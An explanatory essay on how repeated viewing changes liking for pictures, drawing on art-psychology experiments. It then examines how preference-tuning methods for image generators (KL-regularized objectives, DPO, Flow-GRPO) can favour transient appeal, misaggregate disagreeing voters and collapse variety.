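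The mere exposure effect is a change in liking, usually an increase, that comes only from having seen something before. The psychologist Robert Zajonc argued for it in 1968. According to Simply Psychology's *Mere Exposure Effect*, his evidence linked liking to how common a word is, how often people meet each other and how well they know a piece of music. Liking could also cause the exposure, since people choose to meet their friends and replay music they enjoy.

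Experiments avoid this problem by controlling how often people see each item. *Salience Theory of Mere Exposure* (Mrkva and Van Boven, 2020) describes a typical slideshow in which two items appear nine times each, two appear three times and two appear once. More than 100 experiments over 50 years have found that people prefer the items they see more often.

The increase doesn't continue forever. A 2017 meta-analysis by Montoya and colleagues, which Mrkva and Van Boven also draw on, combined 268 curves from 81 articles. For things people see, though not for sounds, liking followed an inverted U, rising with the first exposures and later falling. A simple formula for such a curve is

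liking after n viewings = a + bn − cn²

Here a is liking at the start, b is the gain from each early viewing, and c determines how quickly that gain shrinks. Liking peaks after b/(2c) viewings and returns to its starting level after b/c. With invented values of b = 0.10 and c = 0.002, liking would peak after 25 viewings, 1.25 points above the start, and return to its starting level after 50.

With this formula, liking that rises and then stays flat also produces a positive c, so the fitted curve may show a fall that isn't in the data. The result also doesn't show how many times people can view a particular picture before they tire of it. Montoya and colleagues concluded that no existing explanation adequately accounts for the effect.

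### Why familiar things become more likable

One explanation is processing fluency, since repetition makes an item easier to take in. In one version of this theory, the effect should be stronger when people don't realize they have seen the item before, because they then don't attribute the ease to repetition. Mrkva and Van Boven point out that more recent experiments suggest the opposite, with a smaller effect or none when people are unaware of the exposure.

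Zajonc proposed that people are naturally wary of new things and relax after several harmless encounters. This could explain why liking rises and then levels off, but not why it would fall.

van Paasschen, Bacci and Melcher (2015), in *The Influence of Art Expertise and Training on Emotion and Preference Ratings*, describe a two-factor account that adds boredom. At first people like an item more because they learn that it isn't a threat, but with too much exposure they get bored. The psychologist David Stang argued that learning is itself rewarding. People learn simple things faster, so they should also tire of them sooner. If that is right, a simple, striking picture could win a first vote against a complex one and lose after a month of daily viewing.

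Mrkva and Van Boven propose a fourth explanation, salience. They argue that a repeated item stands out from the items around it, so the effect depends on how often people see it relative to other things. They compared earlier experiments in which people rated Chinese characters that had each appeared nine times.

| How often other characters in the slideshow appeared | Average liking of the characters shown nine times (−3 to +3) |
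|---|---|
| 3 times | 0.77 |
| 81 times | 0.20 |
| 243 times | −0.02 |

These figures come from different experiments, so something else could explain the differences. Mrkva and Van Boven therefore ran an experiment that varied relative and absolute exposure separately. When an item appeared nine times, people liked it more if the other items appeared less often. Absolute exposure had no significant effect.

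Robert Bornstein's 1989 meta-analysis also suggests that relative exposure matters. It found a moderate effect on liking when a presentation mixed several items and no significant effect when the presentation contained only one. However, the 2017 meta-analysis found the inverted U with both kinds of presentation, so relative exposure is probably not the whole explanation.

Relative exposure could also affect the votes. On Pick-a-Pic, the winning image stays on the screen, so a user who picks the same image several times in a row has seen it more times than each new challenger. Familiarity could help that image keep winning, or boredom could help the challenger. In the recorded votes, either effect would look the same as one image being better.

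### Satiation and recovery

Satiation is a fall in liking caused by repeated or prolonged exposure. It can wear off, unlike a fall in liking caused by discovering a fault in the picture. Someone who is sick of a poster may enjoy it again after a year without seeing it.

The timing of a test can change its result. Suppose seeing a picture ten times in a row adds 1.0 point of liking through familiarity and takes away 1.2 through boredom. A viewer who rates the picture immediately will like it 0.2 points less than before the ten viewings. If the effect of boredom has shrunk to 0.3 points a week later and the effect of familiarity remains, the same viewer will like it 0.7 points more than before the ten viewings.

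Earlier experiments fit this pattern. Cutting (2003) summarizes them as showing weak exposure effects after short delays, relatively strong ones after delays of up to two weeks, and often the strongest effects for exposure in everyday life. Van Paasschen and colleagues cite Stang's observation that most exposure studies with paintings had no delay, which may be one reason the effect seems weaker for paintings than for other things. This evidence for recovery is indirect, because a delay could also increase liking if people forget where they saw a picture and take its familiarity as a sign that they like it.

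Seeing other things between viewings gives people a break from an item without a long wait. Cutting cites earlier work in which exposure raised liking more when the same item never appeared twice in a row. People naturally see many other things between glances at a picture in their hallway, though they may see fewer between glances at their computer's desktop background.

### Why repeated rating tends to show fatigue

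Some studies find that people rate pictures lower and lower over repeated viewings, which seems to contradict the mere exposure effect. *Aesthetic Processing Differences Between Representational and Defamiliarized Photographic Images* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the two kinds of study give people different tasks. In exposure studies, people look at the pictures without judging them and rate them afterward, while in fatigue studies they judge the pictures again and again.

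An exposure study usually compares often-seen and rarely seen pictures at the end of the session, so the viewer is equally tired of the task when judging both. A fatigue study instead compares early ratings with late ones, so boredom with the task can be mistaken for boredom with the pictures.

Liu and colleagues showed 40 people 40 grayscale photographs of buildings. Half the photographs were ordinary, and half combined nine exposures into one image that was hard to make out. People saw each photograph for five seconds, judged it "beautiful" or "not beautiful," and repeated the whole set after a two-minute break.

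Viewers' answers hardly changed on the second viewing. They called 59% of the ordinary photographs beautiful the first time and 57% the second, while for the layered photographs the figures were 30% and 31%. But the late positive potential, an electrical brain response that researchers associate with sustained attention and evaluation, became clearly weaker for the ordinary photographs and not for the layered ones.

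One interpretation is that people started to lose interest in the ordinary photographs before their answers showed it, while they still had something to work out in the layered ones. A small change in liking could easily fail to show up in yes-or-no answers or in votes. But a weaker brain response doesn't necessarily mean less enjoyment, and people called the ordinary photographs beautiful about twice as often as the layered ones in both viewings. Liu and colleagues also warn that the second viewing always came in the second half of the session, so general tiredness may have contributed.

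### Impressionist paintings in a lecture hall

Cutting tested the effect of exposure using real paintings. He started with 66 Impressionist works connected with the painter and collector Gustave Caillebotte, and matched each to a work of similar date, style and subject by the same artist. He and an assistant then searched Cornell University's libraries and found 4,232 reproductions of these 132 works in 980 books.

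Students tended to prefer the painting in each pair that had been published more often, by about 57% to 43% for pairs in color. They recognized fewer than 3% of the paintings, so they weren't simply choosing ones they remembered.

Adults' preference for the more published paintings could mean that exposure creates liking, or that publishers choose better paintings. Cutting tried to separate the two explanations by testing children aged six to nine, who had seen much less art. The children chose the more published painting only 51% of the time, which Cutting takes as evidence for exposure. However, they seemed to like paintings with brighter colors, so they may have been judging by different standards from the adults.

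A later experiment varied exposure directly. At the start of 21 lectures in a perception course, students saw 12 or 13 paintings for about two seconds each, without comment. Over the course, the less published painting in each of 51 pairs appeared four times and the more published one once. In a later class, 116 students saw the pairs side by side and chose the painting they liked better.

Students in Cutting's experiment who had seen the paintings in lecture slides chose the more published one in each pair 48% of the time, compared with 57% among students who took part two years earlier without the slides. The slides had shown the less published painting for about eight seconds and the more published one for about two. Of the 50 pairs in which that share changed, it fell in 41. On the usual Elo scale, a shift from 57% to 48% is about 63 points, not far below the 79-point gain that Microsoft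 AI announced for its new generator.

The effect was still present when students were tested 12 to 84 days after the lecture slides, so the extra liking wasn't just a momentary feeling of ease. Something other than the picture itself can therefore influence liking for weeks. The main weakness is that Cutting compared students from different years instead of assigning them to groups at random.

Cutting argues that exposure inside and outside the classroom can explain all these preferences without any role for quality. The experiment does show that the students weren't judging quality alone, because showing the slides didn't make any painting better. But the two works in each pair were chosen to be similar, so they differed little in quality. A small effect of familiarity could change many of these choices without visibly affecting choices between a good painting and a bad one.

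Cutting claimed only that exposure helps to maintain an artistic canon, the set of works that a culture holds in high regard, not that it created the canon. *Mere Exposure and Aesthetic Realism*, his later reply to a critic, lists exposure as one of six influences on the canon, alongside early purchases by collectors, acceptance by museums, publicity at the time, selection by curators and continued attention from art historians. He adds that he left quality out because he didn't know how to measure it, not because he thought it was irrelevant.

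### Whether bad paintings get worse

Meskin, Phelan and colleagues (2013), in *Mere Exposure to Bad Art*, tested whether exposure would also make people like bad paintings. The bad paintings they chose were by Thomas Kinkade, an American painter of glowing cottages and landscapes whose work many critics despise. The good ones were little-known landscapes by the Victorian artist John Everett Millais that roughly match Kinkade's in subject and color.

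*University of Tennessee lecturer investigates response to 'bad' art* (2013) reports that the researchers showed 57 students some of the paintings more often than others during seven weeks of classes. The students then rated all 60 images from the experiment on a ten-point scale. According to University of Leeds' *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it*, the experiment involved more than 100 students in total, including a control group that saw the paintings only when rating them.

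The more often students had seen a Kinkade, the less they liked it. Of the two universities that announced the results, Leeds states that students liked the Millais paintings more after exposure, while Tennessee states that their liking didn't change significantly. Both descriptions would fit a small rise that could have been chance. Neither announcement gives the size of the fall for Kinkade.

Meskin and colleagues conclude that the effect of exposure on liking depends on a picture's quality. On their account, viewers may not notice at first how garish the colors are or how worn-out the imagery is, but they do after repeated viewing. Meskin compares this to a badly made ale whose faults become obvious only after a few drinks, which resembles the first-sip explanation of New Coke. If this is true of pictures in general, votes based on a quick look will overrate some of them.

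The result has other possible explanations. If students found Kinkade's scenes simpler than Millais's, on Stang's account they would have got bored of them sooner, whether or not the paintings were bad. Salience could also contribute. Mrkva and Van Boven argue that repetition makes reactions more extreme, so a picture that people already dislike may benefit less from exposure, or not at all. Meskin and colleagues, however, argue that Kinkade's paintings aren't negative in the sense psychologists usually mean.

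The choice of artists is a more basic problem. Cutting objects that nobody can generalize from one bad artist to all bad art. He asks for at least two bad and two good artists, all from the same period, with matching results within each pair. The artists in this experiment were from different periods. Hyperallergic's *Bad Art Definitely Bad, Science Confirms* shows two of the paintings the students saw, a Millais from 1892 and a Kinkade from 2002. Even so, Cutting accepts the idea that exposure may work differently for good and bad art.

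The researchers also had trouble finding more bad art. In *How do you know if 'bad' art really is bad?*, Meskin, Moore and colleagues say they considered using Armen Eloyan's paintings in a follow-up experiment, but dropped the idea because they started to like the paintings after looking at them for a while. They reasoned that if the paintings were really bad, they should have come to like them less.

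The follow-up would be circular if researchers removed every "bad" painting that they came to like with repeated viewing. The remaining paintings would be more likely to lose appeal with exposure for other people too, so the experiment could confirm the theory because of how the researchers chose the paintings. A fair test needs someone to decide which paintings are bad before anyone checks how repeated viewing changes liking for them.

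### Portraits that need effort

In *When Challenging Art Gets Liked*, Belke, Leder and Carbon (2015) compared portraits that people found easy to make sense of with portraits they found difficult. The easy ones included works by Leonardo da Vinci and Manet, and the difficult ones included works by Picasso, Klee and Baselitz.

They used the repeated evaluation technique, which Carbon and Leder had developed to study designed objects such as cars. People first rate how much they like each item. They then judge every item on many other scales, which makes them think about it from different angles, and finally rate their liking again. In the first portrait experiment, 24 people each judged ten portraits on 20 scales. Another 24 people looked attentively at each portrait 20 times, for 2.9 seconds at a time, which gave them about the same viewing time as the first group.

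Belke and colleagues split each group in half by knowledge of art. The table shows average liking, on a scale from 1 to 7, for the half of each group that knew less. The third and fourth rows come from later experiments, the last of which used a new set of portraits.

| What people did between the two liking ratings | People | Easy portraits | Difficult portraits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged each portrait on 20 scales | 12 | 4.30 → 4.42 | 2.72 → 3.78 |
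| Looked at each portrait 20 times for 2.9 seconds | 12 | 4.02 → 4.22 | 3.00 → 2.90 |
| Looked at each portrait 20 times for 0.5 seconds | 11 | 4.04 → 4.30 | 3.06 → 3.27 |
| Judged each portrait on 20 scales (new portraits) | 12 | 4.43 → 4.13 | 2.48 → 3.25 |

Liking rose clearly only for the difficult portraits, and only when people had actively evaluated them. Belke and colleagues think people enjoyed the difficult portraits more because the questions helped them find meaning. The easy portraits needed no such effort, so evaluating them added little. The result also shows that 200 judgments in a row don't have to cause fatigue, perhaps because people answered a different question each time they returned to a portrait.

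The gain in the first experiment was large, about one standard deviation, and it appeared again with different portraits. But with 12 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only large effects, so it may have missed a small gain in the groups that just looked. After the half-second viewings, liking rose by about 0.2 points for both kinds of portrait, among people who knew more about art as well as those who knew less. None of these changes was statistically significant, but they are consistent with a weak mere exposure effect.

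**The results for people who knew more about art are harder to explain.** They came to like the difficult portraits more after just looking at them for 2.9 seconds at a time (liking rose from 3.68 to 4.08), but showed no clear gain after judging them on the 20 scales. Belke and colleagues suggest that these viewers ask their own questions about a picture and that the scales interfered with this. They call this explanation speculative.

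The easy portraits stayed ahead of the difficult ones, but in the first experiment their lead in liking shrank from 1.58 points to 0.64. They would probably still have won most votes, by a smaller margin. A reward model trained on first impressions would have ranked the two groups correctly but exaggerated the difference between them. For a pair that started closer together, the same change could have reversed the winner. The session took about 45 minutes, so it is unclear whether the change would have lasted until the next day.

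### New pictures in a familiar style

People who use an image generator may see hundreds of outputs in a similar style. This repetition can affect how much they like the style, even if no single picture repeats.

Belke and colleagues tested this with 24 people, who judged a set of portraits on the 20 scales and then rated how much they liked different portraits by the same artists in a closely similar style. They liked the new difficult portraits as much as the first ones, so the benefit of thinking about one Picasso didn't carry over to the next. They rated the new easy portraits 0.94 points lower than the first ones. Half the participants saw the two sets in the opposite order, so the drop can't be due simply to worse portraits in one set.

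Belke and colleagues hadn't expected the easy pictures to lose appeal when people saw more of the same kind, which didn't happen with the difficult ones. They suggest that the new portraits looked so much like the old ones that the differences disrupted people's sense of ease. People may also have been bored with the style. Belke and colleagues warn that the situation was artificial and that people may well enjoy several easy pictures in one style under other conditions.

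Other evidence suggests the opposite. Cutting describes an experiment, published by Monahan, Murphy and Zajonc in 2000, in which repeated exposure to particular Chinese characters or polygons increased liking for them and, by a smaller amount, for new characters or polygons of the same kind. So familiarity with a style can make people like a new picture in that style more, at least when the pictures are plain shapes with little meaning.

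### Repeated viewing of generated images

No published experiment appears to have shown people the same AI-generated images many times and tracked how much they like them. The evidence from paintings may not carry over to generated images, because people can look for an artist's intention in a difficult portrait. Belke and colleagues think this search for meaning is what makes such portraits rewarding. A viewer who sees a strange detail in a generated image and believes that nobody meant anything by it may not look for an explanation.

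The closest long-term evidence comes from people who work with these tools. In *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2025) surveyed and interviewed Chinese digital painters every year from 2021 to 2025. Seventeen painters started the study and 13 completed the last round. Their feelings about generative AI moved from curiosity to anxiety and from excitement to fatigue, and finally toward calmer reflection.

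This fatigue could partly be satiation with the look of generated images. Meng and colleagues cite other research in which artists described such images as "overly polished" but emotionally hollow. But the painters also had reasons to be tired of the technology itself. They worried about copyright and their livelihoods, and some adopted the tools reluctantly because other artists were using them. The generators also changed a lot between 2021 and 2025, so the painters weren't reacting to one kind of picture.

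## What the tuning objective maximizes

Preference tuning only raises the average score of the generator's images and does not account for how liking changes with repeated viewing. Many tuning methods share one formula for how far to raise that average. The formula has an exact solution, which shows what a tuned generator would produce if training worked perfectly.

### The objective and its solution

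For a given prompt, a generator is a probability distribution over images. Let π_ref(x) be the chance that the reference model produces image x, π(x) the chance that the tuned generator does, and r(x) the image's score. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the usual objective, which developers first used for language models:

maximize: average of r(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

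The average is over images from the tuned generator. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart the two generators are:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = average of log(π(x) / π_ref(x))

The KL divergence between the tuned generator and the reference model is zero if the two are identical, and large if the tuned generator often makes images that the reference model rarely makes. The number β sets how heavily the objective penalizes this divergence. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on outputs like those it was trained on, and without the penalty the generator might collapse to a few high-scoring outputs.

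Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the solution step by step. Putting both parts under one average and dividing by −β turns the problem into minimizing the average of

log(π(x) / π_ref(x)) − r(x)/β

Now define a new distribution, π*(x) = π_ref(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z, where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. The quantity to minimize becomes KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z. Z doesn't depend on the tuned generator, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions match. The best tuned generator is therefore π* itself:

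π(x) ∝ π_ref(x) · exp(r(x)/β)

Tuning keeps the reference model's images and changes how often each one appears. Suppose the reference model makes nine plain sunsets for every vivid one, and the vivid sunset wins 73% of votes against the plain one, a score lead of 1.0. With β = 0.5, the ratio of vivid to plain rises by a factor of e², or about 7.4, and vivid sunsets go from 10% of the output to 45%. With β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000 and plain sunsets practically disappear, although 27% of voters preferred them.

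Only the ratio r/β matters, so doubling all the scores has the same effect as halving β. Reward models use different scales, which makes values of β hard to compare between papers.

### Tuning without a reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same solution from the votes alone. Rafailov and colleagues solve the formula for the score:

r(x) = β log(π(x) / π_ref(x)) + β log Z

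The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two scores, and Z is the same for both images from one prompt, so it cancels:

P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β [log(π(a)/π_ref(a)) − log(π(b)/π_ref(b))]))

This equation predicts votes using only the two generators. DPO adjusts the tuned generator so that the predictions fit the recorded votes as closely as possible, with larger updates for pairs that the current model orders wrongly. The finished generator contains an implied reward model, since β times the log ratio is a score.

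Applying this to images is harder because nobody can compute π(x) for a diffusion model. *Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision* (2025) explains that an exact calculation would have to add up the probabilities of every noise-removal sequence that ends in the same image. Diffusion-DPO, the first version for images, uses two substitutions to avoid this sum. According to *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (2025), it first replaces the KL divergence between finished images with a larger quantity, the divergence between whole noise-removal sequences. It then uses errors in removing noise as a stand-in for probabilities.

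In practice, the method adds noise to a stored winning image and measures how well the tuned generator and the reference model each predict that noise. It does the same with the losing image. *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) writes the comparison as

Δ = (tuned error − reference error on the winner) − (tuned error − reference error on the loser)

Training lowers Δ. The tuned generator can do this by getting better at the winner or worse at the loser. It can also get worse at both, as long as it worsens more on the loser. Lambert describes a similar problem in language models, where DPO often makes both answers less likely and may shift probability to outputs that nobody has judged.

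Using noise errors is also an approximation. *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (2026) lists it among the assumptions behind its analysis and notes that it is standard in this line of work. So for images, DPO is meant to reach the solution above but is not guaranteed to.

### When the two routes differ

In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) work out when DPO matches the two-stage route of fitting a reward model and then tuning on it. With unlimited votes, both routes reach the best solution if the reward model can represent the true score and the generator can represent π*. When only the generator is too limited, the two-stage route does at least as well as DPO, because it learns the correct score and then finds the best generator available. When only the reward model is too limited, DPO does at least as well as the two-stage route, because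 it doesn't need a reward model.

Image tuning probably involves both limitations, because developers often train only a small set of added weights instead of the whole generator, and a reward model such as PickScore reduces each image to one number. Shi and colleagues find that when both limitations are present, either route can perform better.

When votes are limited and only a few features matter, the two-stage route has an advantage over DPO. If a score depends on 10 of 1,000 possible features, DPO's error after n votes is on the order of 1,000/n, while a reward model designed to select a few important features can reduce the error to about 69/n, ignoring constants.

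Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, claim that the equivalence can fail for a more basic reason, which is that DPO's derivation assumes the best tuned generator makes the winning image more often than the losing one. Suppose the reference model makes the loser 100 times as often as the winner, the winner scores 1.0 higher, and β is 0.5. Tuning multiplies the winner's relative frequency by 7.4, so the best tuned generator still makes the loser about 13.5 times as often. According to them, DPO and the two-stage route optimize different objectives in such cases.

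This claim seems too strong. Their formula for the two-stage solution is the one DPO uses, and the algebra doesn't require the winner to become the more common image. If many people vote on the pair, DPO should settle at the same 13.5 to 1 ratio. The example does show that the objective itself can leave a generator mostly producing images that voters reject.

DPO fails more clearly when each pair has only one vote, because it can keep improving its fit by widening the gap between the winner's and loser's implied scores, whatever the value of β. Yang and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Fisch and colleagues that these scores can grow toward infinity.

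### Reinforcement learning and reward gradients

Reinforcement learning tunes a generator toward higher scores by trial and error. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies it to flow-matching models, which are closely related to diffusion models and follow a fixed path from noise to image. Because trial and error needs variation, the method adds randomness to each step without changing the overall distribution of images.

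*Flow-GRPO* uses group-relative tuning, which compares each image with others made from the same prompt. The comparison takes the form of an advantage:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Training applies this advantage to every denoising step that produced the image, and a KL penalty at each step keeps the generator close to the reference model. To save time, training used 10 steps per image, compared with 40 in testing.

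Dividing by the standard deviation changes the objective slightly. When all the images for a prompt score about the same, it magnifies the small differences between them, so the balance between score and penalty varies from prompt to prompt.

*ImageReward* uses gradients from the reward model to update the generator's weights directly. This method optimizes the same kind of score, but it moves toward the solution above only if the developer adds a KL penalty.

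These methods differ in how much compute they need, how stable they are, and how closely they approach π*. None of them adds information about why voters preferred an image.

### A score with a lasting part and a transient part

Suppose again that an image's score has a lasting part v and a transient part t, so that r = v + t, and that across the reference model's images the two follow a joint normal distribution. Multiplying a normal distribution by exp(r/β) moves its averages and leaves its spread unchanged:

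change in average v = (var v + cov) / β

change in average t = (var t + cov) / β

Here var is the variance of each part and cov is the covariance between them, which is positive if images with more lasting value also tend to have more transient appeal. The table uses the invented values var v = 0.25, var t = 0.75 and β = 0.5. The last two rows assume that each vote compares a random image from the tuned generator with a random image from the reference model.

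| | cov = 0 | cov = −0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in average lasting part | +0.5 | −0.1 |
| Change in average transient part | +1.5 | +0.9 |
| Change in average score | +2.0 | +0.8 |
| Votes the tuned generator wins | 82% | 66% |
| Votes it would win on the lasting part alone | 61% | 48% |

If the two parts are uncorrelated, tuning improves both, but three quarters of the gain in score is transient. People would still prefer the tuned generator after the transient part had faded.

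When the covariance is −0.3, tuning slightly lowers the images' lasting value, yet the tuned generator wins about two votes in three against the old one. A developer who checked the result with a new round of quick votes would conclude that the tuning had clearly worked.

Lasting value falls only if the covariance is negative and larger in size than var v. In this example, that requires a fairly strong negative correlation between the two parts, below about −0.58. It can't happen unless the transient part varies more than the lasting part. Nobody appears to have measured either quantity for generated images. A negative correlation is plausible if striking, simple pictures win quick votes but become tiresome sooner. Malformed hands push the correlation in the positive direction, because they hurt a picture both at first sight and later.

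Raising the penalty weight β shrinks both changes in the same proportion. If tuning lowers lasting value, a higher β makes the loss smaller, but a developer would need a different score to turn it into a gain.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) studies the same kind of split, with a reward equal to true utility plus an error. If the error is independent of utility and extreme errors are sufficiently rare, as in a normal distribution, tuning with a KL penalty raises true utility, which matches the first column of the table. If extreme errors are more common, a generator can reach very high scores by making slightly more of the rare images with enormous errors, with almost no gain in utility. Independence between lasting and transient appeal would therefore not guarantee an improvement.

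### Voters who disagree

So far, each image has had one score that applies to everyone. When voters value an image differently, a reward model still fits one score to it, and that score may not be the average of their values.

Suppose that 60% of people prefer image A to image B by 2 logits, the units of the logarithmic score, and 40% prefer B by 4. Members of the first group choose A 88% of the time, and members of the second choose it about 2% of the time. Overall, A wins

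0.6 × 0.88 + 0.4 × 0.02 ≈ 54%

of the votes. But the average utility of B is higher by 0.4, since 0.4 × 4 is more than 0.6 × 2. The second group's stronger feelings hardly affect the result, because someone who already chooses B nearly every time can't add much by liking it more.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove a general version of this. When all pairs are equally likely to be compared, a Bradley–Terry score fitted to pooled votes ranks items by their Borda count, which here is an item's average chance of beating the others. In the example, the fitted score puts A ahead by 0.14. With β = 0.5, tuning on that score would raise the ratio of A to B by about a third, while tuning on average utility would cut it by more than half.

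Siththaranjan and colleagues call anything that affects votes but isn't an input to the reward model "hidden context." Their examples include the voter's identity, the date of the vote, and the question the voter answered, which matters when a reward model is trained on several datasets with different instructions. The number of times a voter has already seen an image would also count. If some votes came from first looks and others from tenth looks, the fitted score would blend them by average win rate. If all the votes came from first looks, they would contain no information about the tenth.

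An image's Borda count also depends on which other images people compared it with. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two equally common types of user and three possible outputs.

| Output | Utility to type A | Utility to type B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |

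Output 2 correctly ranks first when output 3 makes up 2% of the comparison data, but output 1 overtakes it when that share rises to 4%, even though nobody's preferences have changed. Collecting more votes in the same proportions wouldn't correct the ranking.

In another example from the paper, one third of users strongly want long summaries, one third strongly want short ones, and one third slightly prefer medium ones. Short and long summaries each have higher average utility than medium ones, but a medium summary wins 50.3% of the votes against either. A bland image could likewise narrowly beat two bolder ones that different people love.

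Shirali and colleagues also found a mismatch in survey data. They used a survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle, and estimated how much each political group favored each answer. The answer with the highest Borda count was every group's second or third choice.

No method can recover average utility from anonymous votes alone. Knowing which votes came from the same person helps, and Shirali and colleagues show that even two votes per person allow an approximate correction to DPO. Pick-a-Pic's user IDs would make this correction possible for images.

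### How much average utility tuning can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the possible loss with a quantity called distortion:

distortion = best achievable average utility / average utility after tuning

Distortion is a worst case over all possible populations of users. A distortion of 3 means that, for some population, tuning delivers a third of the utility it could have. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and each user votes according to a personal Bradley–Terry model. A number s, separate from the penalty β, determines how consistently users choose what they prefer. At s = 5, a user whose utilities for two items are 0 and 1 chooses the better one 99% of the time.

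The table gives the results for large s and unlimited votes. Nash learning instead looks for a generator that no other permitted generator would beat in a majority of votes.

| Method | No limit on distance from the reference model | With a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, with one vote per user | At least about s/2 | At least about s/2 |
| Nash learning | About s/2 | About s/2 |
| Reward model plus tuning, or DPO | At least about s, at most on the order of s² | Can grow exponentially with s, or have no bound at all |

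Some loss is unavoidable because the picture with the highest average utility can't always be identified from votes. For example, a small minority may love one picture and have no interest in the rest, while everyone else slightly prefers every other picture to it. If the groups are the right sizes, every pair of pictures splits the vote evenly. The beloved picture has much higher average utility, but the votes would be the same whichever picture it was.

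The exponential loss comes from a mismatch between the pictures people compared and those the generator makes. Suppose nearly all votes compare picture A or B with picture C, which the reference model almost never produces. The reward model fits those comparisons closely, at the expense of the rare votes between A and B. The KL limit then prevents the tuned generator from making many Cs, so tuning mainly shifts its output between A and B, based on scores that may rank them in the wrong order.

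Developers who tune a new generator on old votes, such as those in Pick-a-Pic, create this kind of mismatch. But these bounds describe the worst populations Gölz and colleagues could construct, not typical ones. They also leave open whether the exponential loss can occur when the compared images come from the reference model itself.

### The hundredth similar image

Even a reward model that perfectly captured every user's reaction to a single image would not measure variety across images. The objective averages r(x) over images, and r(x) depends only on the prompt and that one image, so a generator that makes the same high-scoring picture 100 times gets the same reward as one that makes 100 different pictures with that score.

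People don't necessarily value images this way, because of satiation. As an invented example, suppose someone looks at 100 pictures in two styles. Pictures in style A score 1.0 and those in style B score 0.8, but each picture is worth 0.01 less for every earlier one in the same style.

| Mix of pictures | Total score | Total value to the viewer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 in style A | 100 | 50.5 |
| 60 in style A, 40 in style B | 92 | 66.5 |
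| 50 in style A, 50 in style B | 90 | 65.5 |

The mix with the highest total score is the worst of the three for the viewer. A vote between one picture in each style would correctly favor A, but adding up that result 100 times leads to the wrong mix.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DiverseGRPO*, describe how training without a penalty reaches the one-style outcome. They divide a generator's output into types, such as different compositions or styles. If type k has a share w_k of the output and an average score of r_k, its share changes as

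rate of change of w_k = w_k × (r_k − average score)

Tuning increases the share of every image type that scores above average. This raises the average, so types that it overtakes start to shrink. Eventually only the highest-scoring type remains, even if its lead is tiny. Researchers call this mode collapse. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) notes that standard group-relative training scores each sample separately and ignores how varied the whole set is.

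### Whether the KL term preserves variety

The tuning objective includes a KL penalty partly to keep images varied, and experiments in *Flow-GRPO* support this use. When Liu and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore without the penalty, image quality held up but visual diversity collapsed. With a suitable penalty, the generator reached the same high reward without that collapse, though training took longer.

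In the two-style example, the penalty can lead to the best mix for the viewer, which is 60% style A. This happens if the reference model makes both styles equally often and β is 0.5. With β = 0.1, the tuned generator would instead make 88% of its pictures in style A. If the reference model had started with 90% in style A, tuning with β = 0.5 would raise that to 93%, further from the best mix.

*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves that, under the penalty for departing from the reference model, equally rewarded options keep the relative frequencies they had before tuning. So if a generator draws nearly every doctor as a middle-aged man before tuning, the penalty favors keeping that proportion, even if the reward model scores other doctors just as highly.

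The KL penalty also has to be strong enough to prevent collapse. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026) shows that with common settings, such as a low penalty weight β, the ideal solution is concentrated on a few outputs, so a model that collapses in those cases has been trained as specified. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure toward collapse to the average-reward part of the objective, which the KL term can oppose but not remove.

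Developers have reasons to keep β low. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that the penalty preserves some of a capable model's diversity but lowers its accuracy in training. Liu and colleagues left the penalty out of their baseline in *DiverseGRPO* because it slowed improvement so much. *Flow-DPPO* (2026), however, used a β of 0.001 while tuning a version of FLUX.2 on several rewards at once, and this small penalty reduced early over-optimization of scores such as PickScore without lowering any final reward.

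For image generators, the usual penalty may also be poorly timed. According to *DiverseGRPO*, the first third of the noise-removal steps accounts for about 66% of the change in diversity, because those steps settle the overall layout. The penalty is divided by the amount of random noise at each step, which is highest early on, so it is weakest during these steps.

DPO's derivation includes the KL term, but this doesn't reliably prevent the problem either. In *Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026), standard DPO's images for the same prompt became less varied as training went on, compared with those from the paper's own method.

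A more direct remedy is to reward variety itself. The method in *DiverseGRPO* makes a group of images for one prompt, sorts them into clusters of similar images, and adds a bonus to each image's score:

bonus = 0.7 × √(images in the group / images in the cluster)

In a group of 16, an image unlike all the others would get a bonus of 2.8, while 15 similar ones would get about 0.7 each. The method also replaces the KL penalty with one that acts only on the early steps. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with PickScore as the reward, the two changes together raised a measure of visual diversity by 19% over the baseline and slightly increased PickScores. This suggests that some of the loss of variety was not necessary for high PickScores.

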